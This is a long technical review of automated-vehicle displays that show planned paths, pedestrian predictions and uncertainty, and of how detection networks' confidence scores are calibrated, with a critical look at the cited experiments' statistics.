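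Colley and colleagues tried the shapes on 280 people in a simulated city, while also varying colour and transparency. The shape had no effect on trust or workload. On the understanding part of the situation awareness questionnaire SART, the line scored 14.44, the double line 12.95 and the cone 12.93. They describe both differences from the line as significant, although they report a p-value of 0.08 for the cone. One participant said the double line was easy to mistake for headlights. The team chose the line for its next experiment, although one participant in that experiment asked for a cone.

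A line can also show braking. The Ulm lines partly did this by getting shorter at lower speeds. Colley and colleagues also suggest chevrons to show direction and a stopping line across the road. Tobias Schneider's team in Stuttgart drew the planned path as a teal line and moved its end back whenever something blocked the road, to show occupants the expected stopping point.

### Icons over pedestrians in virtual reality

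The circles over pedestrians' heads go back to 2020, when Colley, Bräuner and colleagues tested them in virtual reality in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*. Fifteen people, mostly students, each took five five-minute rides through a simulated city. One ride had no display, and the other four showed pedestrians' intentions either on a tablet or above the pedestrians' heads, with two or three states.

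In the two-state version, a purple circle meant that the car had recognised the pedestrian's intention, and a yellow circle meant that it had not. The three-state version replaced purple with the two shades of blue from the 2022 display, one for crossing and one for staying on the pavement. The two-state version did not show what the car expected the pedestrian to do, and one participant called its information useless because they could not spot a wrong prediction in time to intervene.

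Trust averaged 5.33 with three states shown above the pedestrians' heads, compared with 3.86 without a display. Only this version differed significantly from no display in post-hoc tests. It was also the clear favourite, with an average rank of about 1.2 out of 5. (The average printed in the paper is 0.83, which is impossible when ranks start at 1. The mean and standard deviation appear to be swapped.) Workload was low throughout. It was significantly lower with this version than with either tablet display, but not significantly lower than with no display.

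However, the simulated car never made a wrong prediction, because the software had each pedestrian's path in advance. The researchers only added a few encounters in which the car's prediction was uncertain. Predicting what real people will do is much harder, particularly early on, when an occupant would want the prediction. Colley and colleagues cite a survey of methods for predicting human actions in general, in which the best method was right 88% of the time after seeing half of a video but only 51% of the time after seeing a tenth of it.

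### Two experiments on the planned path

In 2022, Colley and colleagues replaced the perfect predictions with those of a real network and added the planned path. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one of eight versions of a film of a ride through the busy centre of Ulm. The versions covered every combination of showing or hiding the detected objects, the predictions and the planned path. In 2023, Colley and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 238 people and four versions, which showed the planned path, the predictions for other vehicles, both or neither. This film lasted nearly seven minutes and came from a prototype vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar.

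| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Street | busy city centre | calm town with roundabouts |
| Planned path | arrows drawn by hand | line from a real planner |
| Predictions | computed icons for pedestrians, hand-drawn arrows for cars | computed lines for vehicles |
| Trust (1–5) without and with the path | 3.54 and 3.11 | 3.41 and 3.71 |
| Workload (1–20) without and with predictions | 9.89 and 12.40 | no significant difference |
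| Rated recognition of pedestrians (1–7) without and with predictions | 5.65 and 4.51 | not measured |
| Rated recognition of vehicles (1–7) without and with predictions | 5.73 and 5.02 | no significant difference |
| Clear what the car will do next (1–7) without and with the path | no significant difference | 4.90 and 5.10 |

Showing the planned path was associated with lower trust in the first experiment and higher trust in the second. In 2022, it had no significant effect on how clear the car's next action was, even though making this clear is the main purpose of showing a path.

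The predictions did worst in the 2022 study. People who saw them rated the scene as more cluttered (4.16 compared with 2.53 on a seven-point scale) and agreed more strongly that they would have performed better than the car. They also gave lower ratings to the car's steering, which was the same in every version, and to its recognition of signposts, which had nothing to do with the predictions. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one feature spreads to others. They also suggest that the icons made people compare their own guesses about each pedestrian with the network's, which takes effort and exposes the network's mistakes.

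In a 2022 study, showing the planned path made people more sure of the reasons for the car's behaviour when the display also coloured the detected objects, and less sure when it didn't (p = 0.023 for the interaction). This may be because people want to see what the path is avoiding, but it is one modest result among many.

Colley and colleagues (2022) report significantly higher workload with the predictions and significantly lower trust with the planned path, but some of their conclusions contradict these results. They write in the discussion that the clutter did not significantly increase cognitive load or decrease trust, and that they found no significant negative effects of showing more information. They then recommend showing all three kinds of information together, with switches to turn each off. They separately infer from the lower ratings that people overtrust automated vehicles.

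The 2023 paper has a similar problem. According to its abstract, showing the predicted paths of other vehicles improved perceived safety, but neither of the two tests of perceived safety in the results section was significant. The comparison of all four versions gave a test statistic of 7.67, just below the 7.81 needed. The other test was also close, with a p-value printed as 0.05, but it tested the display of the vehicle's own planned path, not the predicted paths of other vehicles.

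In the 2023 study, the predictions did raise ratings of the car's driving. Its steering scored 5.93 with them and 5.51 without, and its braking and acceleration scored 5.67 with them and 5.24 without. Participants were told to imagine an automated ride, but a human had driven the prototype to free computing power for recording the data. The graphics therefore improved participants' opinion of an automated system that had not been driving. The researchers calculated the paths afterwards, so the planned path showed what the planner would have done at each moment, while the film showed what the driver did. Colley and colleagues believe the two differed little, and no participant mentioned a difference.

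### Hand-drawn paths, busy streets and unexplained colours

The effects on trust may have been opposite because the path was drawn by hand in 2022 and computed in 2023. However, participants had no obvious way of knowing this, and an editor who has seen the whole film can draw a path that fits the ride very well. In the simulated city of the first 2023 experiment, the software took the paths from the cars' known routes, and no version of the display changed trust significantly.

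Paths made by hand rather than by a real planner have also raised trust. *Increasing trust in fully automated driving* (von Sawitzky, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated augmented-reality windshield to show the car's manoeuvre or path on a map, as a graphic fixed to the road, or as both. According to Colley and colleagues, these displays significantly increased trust. In the 2022 experiment, the only computed predictions were the pedestrian icons. Some of these were wrong, and the predictions were what people disliked most, so a computed path seems to help only if it looks right.

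The streets better explain the difference in workload. In the centre of Ulm, the 2022 display put a circle over the head of each pedestrian the system had assessed, including some who were crossing in front of the car. The 2023 display drew a few lines on the road in a calm town and had no pedestrian icons, so people had much less to read. The word "predictions" therefore covers two quite different displays in these experiments.

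But clutter doesn't explain why the planned path lowered trust, because only the predictions significantly affected the clutter ratings in the 2022 experiment. In 2023, Colley and colleagues mention the contrast between a busy city and a calm town, but use it to explain why their results differ from those of their 2021 segmentation study. They cite the 2022 experiment without discussing why its result for trust was the opposite.

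The instructions also differed. In 2023, the researchers told participants what the lines were, and that blue meant high certainty and red meant low. In the introduction they quote for 2022, they told participants that the vehicle tries to determine what pedestrians and cars intend, but didn't explain any of the colours. Someone who sees arrows turn pink in front of the car without knowing why could easily take this as a warning. That would explain a loss of trust even if the paths were equally good, but nobody has tested this. The participants in 2022 were also younger (26 on average, compared with 36 in 2023), and more of them were women (about three quarters, compared with about half).

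Some of the significant results could be due to chance, because both experiments involved many tests. In 2022, the researchers analysed about 30 ratings, and with three kinds of information that could be shown or hidden, there were seven possible effects on each. With about 210 tests and the usual cut-off of 5%, about ten results would be significant even if the displays had no effect. Dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, a strict correction, lowers it to 0.00024. The results for clutter, complexity and the recognition of pedestrians are still significant after this correction, but those for trust and workload (both p = 0.001) are not. The 2023 experiment had 16 ratings and three possible effects on each, which gives a corrected cut-off of about 0.001, so its result for trust (p = 0.004) is not significant either.

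This correction is strict for trust, which was one of the main questions in both experiments. The path's true effect on trust is also unlikely to have been the same in both. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% range for this effect is roughly −0.7 to −0.2 points in 2022 and +0.1 to +0.5 points in 2023. These ranges don't overlap, so something about the films, graphics, instructions or participants probably did affect the results. An experiment could narrow down the cause by showing the same computed path on a busy and a calm street, with and without an explanation of the colours.

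### A path line among other signals

*Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) describes the experiment with the teal line, which Schneider and his colleagues published in 2021. They built a mock-up van with screens for windows and showed 40 people a filmed ride of nearly nine minutes through Stuttgart. The ride included a slow cyclist, a delivery driver stepping out from behind a van and a car that ignored the right of way. Half the participants saw graphics that explained the ride as it happened, and the other half saw the film without them.

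The graphics included the planned path and a small triangle showing a moving road user's predicted direction. People who saw these graphics also saw light strips that turned yellow or red, text with the speed and destination, and highlights on whatever the car was reacting to. Colley and colleagues report as their main finding that live explanations can reduce negative effects on the user experience. Because the same people saw all of these features, the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the planned path.

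Schneider deliberately did not measure trust. He argues that trust depends heavily on how long someone has used a system, so a single test with first-time users can't support reliable conclusions about it. The same objection applies to both Ulm experiments on the planned path, in which each participant watched one film and then rated how much they trusted the car.

Later papers present some of these findings as clearer than they are. Jansen and colleagues write that trajectory visualizations enhanced the user experience in Schneider's experiment, but the path was only one part of the display. They also write that combining pedestrian detection with trajectories sometimes reduced trust in the 2022 experiment. In that experiment, the planned path reduced trust across all the versions that contained it, and the results section reports no significant effect of combining the path with detection.

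In the 2022 paper, Colley and colleagues make a misleading comparison with the virtual-reality study, which used a different questionnaire. They note that trust reached 5.33 in virtual reality but only around 3 in their own experiment, and conclude that the earlier work would have suggested stronger effects. Their trust scale ends at 5, so participants could not have given a score of 5.33.

Participants have repeatedly asked for the planned path. In the 2022 experiment, people who had not seen it wanted more information about the car's future path than people who had. In Jansen and colleagues' study, participants watched rides over three days with a display that showed only detections and pedestrian intentions, and they also asked to see where the car was going.

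## Where the vehicle's confidence figures come from and how far they are right

The colours along a predicted path and the choice of which detections to draw depend on a confidence figure that a network attaches to its output. The way the network computes this figure does not guarantee that a pedestrian is there in nine out of ten cases labelled "pedestrian, 90%", though an occupant will probably read the label that way.

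### Scores and probabilities

For each candidate object, the network first computes a raw number for every class, which engineers call a logit. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. If the logits for the woman at the kerb are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for signpost, her scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. Many detectors convert each logit separately, so their scores need not add up to 1.

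Training raises the score of the correct class. Once a network gets almost all its training pictures right, it can still improve its training result by making the logits larger, which moves those scores closer to 1 without correcting any answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer mistakes than older ones but their confidence was less accurate, and linked this to their size and training methods.

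Softmax also divides 100% among the classes the network was trained to recognize. If a horse walks onto the road and the network has no class for horses, the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car still add up to 100%, and one of them can be high.

### Fog and unfamiliar objects

A network can be wrong because the scene is noisy or because its training data was lacking. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. For example, a grey shape in fog 60 metres ahead could be a pedestrian or a post, and the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell which. The same is true of a cyclist mostly hidden by a van. More training pictures would not remove this uncertainty, though a radar or a few more metres of approach might. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data is called epistemic. A network trained on too few pictures of horses may fail to recognise one even in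 a perfectly sharp picture, and enough labelled pictures of horses would solve the problem.

The difference matters to a supervising driver. In fog, the driver probably can't see much either, and the sensible response is to slow down. The horse is in plain view, so the driver can identify it better than the car can and take over. A single score doesn't show which case applies. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a paper on path prediction, notes that uncertainty-estimation methods often conflate different types of uncertainty. Bad weather can also cause both types at once, because fog hides things and also makes scenes look unlike the clear days in the network's training data.

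### Measuring calibration error

To check the scores, researchers run the network on labelled pictures, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |share rightₘ − average scoreₘ|

where nₘ is the number of detections in bin m and N is the total. Here is an invented set of 100 detections:

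| Score range | Detections | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.92 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.068 |

The last column adds up to 0.118, so the scores are off by about 12 percentage points on average. The error is largest in the top bin, where a display would show 92% but be right three times in four.

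The average can hide overconfidence in a single bin. If we add 900 candidates that score 0.01, and nine of them are real, their gap is zero and the total error falls from 0.118 to 0.012, but the top bin is as overconfident as before. The formula also counts only detections that the network produced, so a detector that missed half the pedestrians in a street could have a calibration error of zero.

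### Rescaling, repeating and predicting a spread

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, T. With T = 2, the logits for the woman at the kerb become 2, 1 and 0, and her scores become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that engineers choose T using data held out from training, and that accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order. But the same T applies to every picture, so a value that suits clear days will leave the scores too high in fog if the network is more overconfident there.

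Another approach is to compare several answers for the same input. An ensemble uses several networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout sampling runs one network several times and randomly switches off part of it on each run. Training probably covered the case if the answers agree, and probably didn't if they vary widely. Both methods need several times as much computing as a single answer.

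Ensembles and dropout have a poor record on detection. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble of six networks, and dropout with six runs, on a detector that locates objects in 3D from camera images. The calibration error was 0.091 with the ensemble and 0.095 with dropout, compared with 0.086 for the raw scores, and accuracy fell too. Software has to match boxes from different runs that belong to the same object before averaging them, and it often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers.

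Segmentation avoids this problem because each pixel has a fixed position. In *DA-Cal* (2026), an ensemble cut the calibration error of one segmentation network in bad weather from 0.23 to 0.18, while temperature scaling fitted on clear scenes cut it to 0.20. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), whose tests included simulated fog, concludes that ensembles improve the segmentation but do not reliably fix its calibration.

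For positions and paths, a network can predict a spread as well as a best guess. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained theirs to do this for the position of each box by minimising, for each coordinate,

(error)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where σ is the predicted spread. A large σ makes errors cheap but increases the second term. For a given error the sum is smallest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict how wrong it usually is in similar situations. A path predictor can do the same for each future moment, which gives a row of ellipses that usually grow with time. If the figures are right, the ellipse drawn at one σ contains the true position 39% of the time.

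Predicted spreads can be too wide or too narrow. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) shows a predictor whose ellipses were too wide and corrects this with an extra term in training. *Forecasting the Past* deals mainly with the opposite error, a confident wrong path in an unfamiliar scene. It has the predictor forecast a part of the past that the vehicle has already observed. The changes that training on the forecast's error would make to the network's settings differ between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so they can serve as a warning before the real future is known.

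### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from any network's output and replaces the single answer with a set of answers, or a region, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Engineers take N labelled cases that the network did not train on and measure how wrong it was on each. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) gives the rule for the threshold q:

q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N errors

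where ε is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee is that

P(error on the next case ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% chance holds even if the network is bad, but q will then be large.

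For classes, a common measure of error is 1 minus the score of the true class. If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a score of at least 0.2. With the rescaled scores above, those classes are pedestrian and cyclist. For paths, the error can be a distance in metres, and the region is then a circle of radius q around the predicted position.

The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Calibration on clear days therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in fog. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. If a tenth of the cases occur at night, a method that is right 95% of the time by day and 45% at night still meets its 90% target.

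*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on nearly 50,000 recorded paths from nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. It used 1,000 paths to calibrate a circle around the position predicted six seconds ahead, so that the circle would contain the true position 90% of the time. The circle had a radius of 24 metres, wide enough to cover most junctions. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors. But when the circle was calibrated on vehicles driving straight on and tested on vehicles turning, it contained the true position only 66.9% of the time. Restoring the 90% required a radius of at least 30 metres and an advance estimate of how different the new cases might be.

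The predictor in this test assumed that every vehicle keeps its speed and heading, so it was bound to mispredict turns. A trained network would probably predict turns better, but it too would encounter manoeuvres that its training data did not cover well.

### Bad weather and new cities

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on artificially corrupted data, which stood in for bad weather and faulty sensors. They also recalibrated the scores with a curve fitted for each class on uncorrupted data. In the table, the first three rows come from Mahin and colleagues and the rest from Beemelmanns and colleagues:

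| Detector | Calibration error, familiar conditions | Calibration error, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 (night) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 (night) |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 (night) |
| Camera, raw scores | 0.086 | 0.130 (corrupted) |
| Camera, recalibrated | 0.030 | 0.074 (corrupted) |
| Lidar, raw scores | 0.155 | 0.225 (corrupted) |
| Lidar, recalibrated | 0.019 | 0.071 (corrupted) |

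The two studies used different rules for a correct detection, so their figures can be compared only within each study. Recalibration still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. DETR was a weak detector here even in clear weather, so its figures may be a poor guide to better-trained networks of the same type. The night pictures also came from a different dataset, so different cameras and streets may account for part of the increase.

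YOLO11m looks like the exception, since its calibration error even fell at night. But its accuracy, on a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses, fell by more than half. The figures for people show how both can happen. In clear daylight, 75% of its "person" detections were right and it found 55% of the people. At night, 74% were right but it found only 36%. Its confidence in the people it found could stay accurate while it missed many others, and the calibration error doesn't count those misses.

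In segmentation, much of the calibration error in bad weather and darkness seems to come from the network's unfamiliarity with those conditions. In *DA-Cal*, a network trained on clear scenes had a calibration error of 0.33 in such conditions, compared with 0.13 for the same type of network trained on pictures of them. The remaining error can't all be due to fog and darkness as such, because a network can be well calibrated about things it can't see clearly if its scores drop accordingly.

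There is less evidence on how accurate confidence scores are in places where the detector wasn't trained. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and recalibrated a camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where its calibration error was 0.101 with raw scores and 0.051 after recalibration. The error fell to 0.036 when they also adjusted each score according to how closely the detection's internal features resembled those of correct detections from training. They give no comparable figure for Boston, so it isn't clear how much the move to Singapore affected the error.

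### AR-CP

*AR-CP* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Guinea, 2024) combined conformal prediction with a simulated augmented-reality windshield. The design shows the driver the narrowest category that includes all the candidate labels for an object, rather than the labels themselves. Pedestrian and cyclist become "human", and car and truck become "four-wheeler". The windshield shows a model of that category over the object only if the set of labels is larger than a chosen size, so objects the network classifies with high confidence get no graphic.

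The category keeps the conformal guarantee, since if the true class is in the set, it also belongs to the category. Doula and colleagues count this as reducing the average set from about six labels to one on ROAD, a dataset of street videos with 11 classes of road user. This gain is smaller than it sounds, because a category counts as one label however broad it is. A set that contains both "car" and "pedestrian" is replaced by "thing", the top of their hierarchy, which is always right but gives a driver no information. The guarantee also applies only on average across detected objects. The display shows only the uncertain ones, and their labels may be right less often than promised.

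Fifteen people tried the design in virtual reality. They sat at a steering wheel and watched three-minute recordings of snow, heavy rain and darkness. Their task was to count the cars, cyclists, pedestrians or trucks, and they did not drive.

| Average | No display | Box with all candidate labels | AR-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification score | 4.25 | 8.62 | 10.26 |
| Mental load | 15.91 | 14.20 | 12.42 |
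| Situation awareness (SART) | 2.10 | 4.40 | 5.37 |

The differences in mental load and situation awareness were significant, but Doula and colleagues report no test for the identification score. They conclude that the design makes driving safer, which a counting task can't show. The experiment also had no version with an ordinary box and a single label. People may have done better because a bright figure marked something they could hardly see, in which case the conformal set contributed little. The display merges cars and trucks, so it is a little odd that it helped people count trucks, and this also suggests that much of the improvement came from visibility.

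### A pedestrian without a score

All of these methods work on something the network has produced. If a man in a dark coat steps off the kerb at night and the detector proposes no candidate where he is, temperature scaling has no logit to divide and AR-CP has no set of labels to simplify. A display that fades uncertain objects or colours them red would show the road as empty, with no sign of uncertainty.

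In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how often YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, misses an object entirely. They kept every candidate with a score of at least 0.001, far below what a display would show, and 11–18% of the objects still had no matching detection. Changing the threshold or rescaling the scores cannot recover these objects. The figure covers both vehicles and people and counts every object equally, whether it is a distant car or a child at the kerb. The detector was trained on general photographs, so one trained on street scenes might miss fewer.

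Other missed objects do have a score, but it is too low to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold can recover them, but it also produces more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used a form of conformal prediction that limits the share of missed objects. A threshold that kept misses to 20% on clear days led to 28–36% at night. Reducing night-time misses to 20% meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any occupant to use.

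An object that the vehicle detected earlier is easier to handle, because a tracker can keep a record of it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and in its scenario five more misses lead to a crash. During those nine frames, a display could show the car fading. It could not do the same for the man in the dark coat, because the tracker never had a record of him.

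With semantic segmentation, the man's pixels do get scores, because every pixel must belong to some class. But if the network labels them "building" with a score of 0.98, an uncertainty display marks that area as one of the most certain in the picture. An ensemble is slightly more likely to detect him, since one of its networks may find him when the others don't. However, Beemelmanns and colleagues' software discarded any box that appeared in only one of the six runs. This is a reasonable way to remove false detections, but it would also have removed the man if only one run had found him.

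A separate monitor can look for signs that the detector is failing. *TRIM* (2026) follows the internal activity of a lidar detector over several frames. It calls missed detections a "silent" failure because the planner gets no indication of them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and rejects the picture if the two diverge. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that passed this check, compared with 64.3% without the check, so it still missed about one person in six. These were everyday photographs, not driving scenes. Because such a monitor assesses the picture as a whole, it could warn a driver that the car may be overlooking people but could not show where they are.

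## Displays of uncertainty and their effect on drivers and passengers

A confidence figure can affect occupants only if it is presented in a form they can see or feel. Uncertainty displays differ most in how much they reveal about the cause of the doubt. A worried face on the dashboard could mean fog, faded lane markings or a child half hidden by a van. A red line in front of one oncoming car shows that the doubt concerns that car, and a litter bin shaded in the red used for pedestrians shows that the system has mistaken it for one. The accuracy of the underlying figures is a separate question, which some of the experiments below avoided by scripting the figures.

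### One signal for the whole vehicle

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a stylised face in the instrument cluster. It looked confused, held out its open palms and appeared when the automation reached its limits. Participants used the automation while busy with other tasks, and the researchers varied the symbol and the automation's reliability. When the automation failed, people who had the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also had better situation awareness, knew more about the automation's fallibility and rated it higher for trust and acceptance.

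The face raised trust even though it signalled weakness. It appeared only at the system's limits, so its absence during the rest of the drive suggested that all was well. That reassurance is justified only if the face reliably appears when it should.

Also in 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a row of seven bars in the instrument cluster, each standing for one level of certainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who didn't, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Drivers with the bars also trusted the automation less, according to Colley and colleagues (2023). In 2026, Colley and colleagues still cited these two experiments as an example of uncertainty displays raising trust in one study and lowering it in another.

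The difference may come from how often people saw that the automation was uncertain. Bars are always visible, so a driver sees that the automation is less than fully certain even when nothing is wrong. The face could also have helped because people tend to trust machines with human features more. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and neither compared a face with bars.

Colley and colleagues warn that people in cars easily misread percentages or don't understand them at all, even though percentages look more precise. In 2022, Peintner and colleagues tested a bar and a percentage that each showed the automation's confidence about pedestrian crossings, and compared them with no display. *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust was lower with either form and that interaction with the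 system took longer. People may have taken longer because they were thinking more carefully, or because they had trouble deciding what a figure such as 70% should mean for them.

People may learn more from a signal that varies with the automation's certainty than from an alarm. In *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, Heesen and Baumann (2013) found that drivers who received uncertainty information better understood how the system worked than drivers with conventional alarms. The drivers who received uncertainty information also adjusted their trust.

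### A heartbeat in the instrument cluster

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed test of a single overall signal of uncertainty. An animated heart in the instrument cluster beat at 50 beats per minute when the automation's uncertainty was lowest and at 140 when it was highest, with the rate displayed next to it. The screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

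Thirty-four people rode along a motorway in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. About six times, the experimenter asked them to rate their trust in the automation as a percentage. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle. At that speed, a car covers 91 metres in less than three seconds, so the request came before the driver could see the vehicle.

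As the fog thickened, participants with the heartbeat display trusted the automation less, solved fewer search tasks and looked at the road more. Participants without it showed none of these changes in the same fog. The heartbeat group also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the experimenter froze the simulation (p = 0.037).

Drivers who had the heartbeat also took over more safely. Their shortest time to collision, a measure of how close they came to a crash, averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it. They swerved less sharply, with a strongest sideways acceleration of 1.64 m/s² compared with 2.45 m/s². Both groups reacted about equally fast to the takeover request, which suggests that the heartbeat group did better because they already had some idea of what was around them.

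Users of the display reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear weather, and spent 12% of the time before the takeover looking at the heart.

The experiment's design also favored the display. The researchers tied the pulse to visibility, so it was never wrong, and the only failure came when the pulse was at its highest. If the car had failed on a clear road while the pulse was low, people who had learned to rely on the display might have been worse prepared than people who had never seen it. Participants could also see the fog by looking up, so the pulse mostly served as a reminder to look.

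### A light strip and a vibrating seat

A reminder to look up works better if drivers don't have to look at it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, therefore moved the signal to motors in the seat and a light strip on top of the centre console, in the driver's peripheral vision. As uncertainty rose, more of the strip lit up and its colour changed towards red, and at the higher levels it pulsed. He varied the length as well as the colour so that colour-blind drivers could read the strip.

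Five usability experts criticised the first version. They thought drivers might forget what the colours meant, and that full red was too alarming for a low level of doubt. Kunze then changed the strip so that it stayed dark when uncertainty was very low and turned full red only at the two highest levels.

Twenty-four people tried the new version and the heartbeat, one after the other:

| | Heartbeat | Light strip and seat |
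|---|---|---|
| Time until people looked at the road after uncertainty first rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of time looking at the road, lowest uncertainty | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of time looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Search tasks solved per minute, lowest uncertainty | 29.9 | 30.9 |
| Overall user experience (1–7) | 4.27 | 5.38 |

The time to look up differed significantly (p = 0.006). With the heartbeat, looking up took longer than the seven seconds between the takeover request and the collision in the earlier experiment. In a later simulator study, Kunze found that the strip and seat also reduced the effort of monitoring and kept the benefits for trust and driving.

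A red strip and a buzzing seat make drivers look at the road, but drivers then have to work out for themselves whether the problem is the fog, the lane markings or the van ahead.

### Lower trust for a driver and for a passenger

Lower trust can be good or bad, depending on how much trust was justified. A supervising driver who keeps working on a tablet in thick fog trusts the car too much, so a display that makes them trust it less and look up is useful. In the heartbeat experiment, each percentage point of lower trust went with 0.064 fewer solved search tasks a minute, or about two fewer for a 30-point drop. This is only a correlation, and people may have trusted the car less because they had looked up and seen the fog.

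The drop in trust has to come at the right time. If a row of bars lowers trust as much on a clear, empty motorway as in poor conditions, the driver may switch off automation that drives more safely than they do. An average trust score doesn't show when trust fell, so the lower trust that Helldin's and Peintner's teams found could be an improvement or a loss. The heartbeat results are more informative because they show that trust fell as visibility got worse.

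A display that shows uncertainty rising gives a Level 3 driver time to put down a tablet before a takeover request. If the request comes without warning, the driver has only a few seconds to do this and take control.

A Level 4 passenger can do almost nothing with an uncertainty signal. If the chance that the car has overlooked somebody rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a driver can look up and brake. A passenger can ask the car to stop or decide not to ride in it again, but neither will help the person in the road in the next two seconds. The car has to respond to its own uncertainty by slowing down or stopping, and a display that explains this manoeuvre may be more useful to a passenger than one that shows the uncertainty behind it.

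These displays mostly affect how passengers feel, and the effect varies from person to person. In Jansen and colleagues' 2024 study, one participant who watched a film overlaid with the car's detections and predictions constantly felt as if the car was about to hit someone. Another found it less worrying to know what was going on "in the car's head".

Colley and colleagues (2023) accept that showing uncertainty may make some users nervous, and they consider this desirable for people who expected too much of the technology. But their participants imagined being passengers, so nervousness could not have made the ride safer, though it could still help people decide whether to get into such a car. A video on a website might work as well for this as a display in the vehicle, and Colley and colleagues also suggest using their graphics this way.

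### Colour and transparency on the road ahead

To show where the doubt lies, a designer has to attach it to something in the scene. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) showed uncertainty about steering as a large coloured area on a picture of a road, and uncertainty about speed as a set of bars. They varied 11 properties of these graphics, including hue, size, transparency, sharpness and flashing, each in three steps.

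The 46 participants put the three pictures for each property in order. The sorting score is 1 if everyone chooses the same order. Hue, which ran from blue through purple to red, scored highest, with 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. Transparency also did well, with 0.91 and 0.87. Hue was the clear favourite when participants rated each property's suitability out of 100, with 83 for steering and 79 for speed. Transparency came second for steering, with 68.

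These scores don't directly measure how well colour shows uncertainty, because participants sorted the pictures by urgency. The researchers chose urgency after people in the pilot study struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. Nearly everyone already associates red with urgency. Participants also saw the three steps side by side on a monitor, whereas a driver sees one at a time and has to remember the others.

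With the changed wording, participants sorted four of the properties, including saturation and sharpness, in the opposite direction from people in earlier research on maps. A blurred or pale area on a map suggests vague data that the reader should treat with caution, but when a car's system is uncertain about a pedestrian, the driver has a reason to look at her and may expect a stronger graphic. If the display fades her outline because the detector's confidence is low, she becomes less noticeable just when the driver should check.

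In the first of their two 2023 experiments, Colley and colleagues compared three shapes of path in a simulated city, each shown with or without colour and with or without transparency. Coloured paths changed from blue to red with distance, and transparent paths faded out. Each of the 280 participants saw either one of these 12 versions or a version with no graphics.

None of the 12 designs differed significantly from no display in trust (p = 0.36 across all versions), perceived safety (p = 0.65) or mental workload (p = 0.75). Ratings on the understanding part of the SART questionnaire did vary significantly across the versions, but follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two of them. With only about 21 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences from no display, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so smaller effects may well exist.

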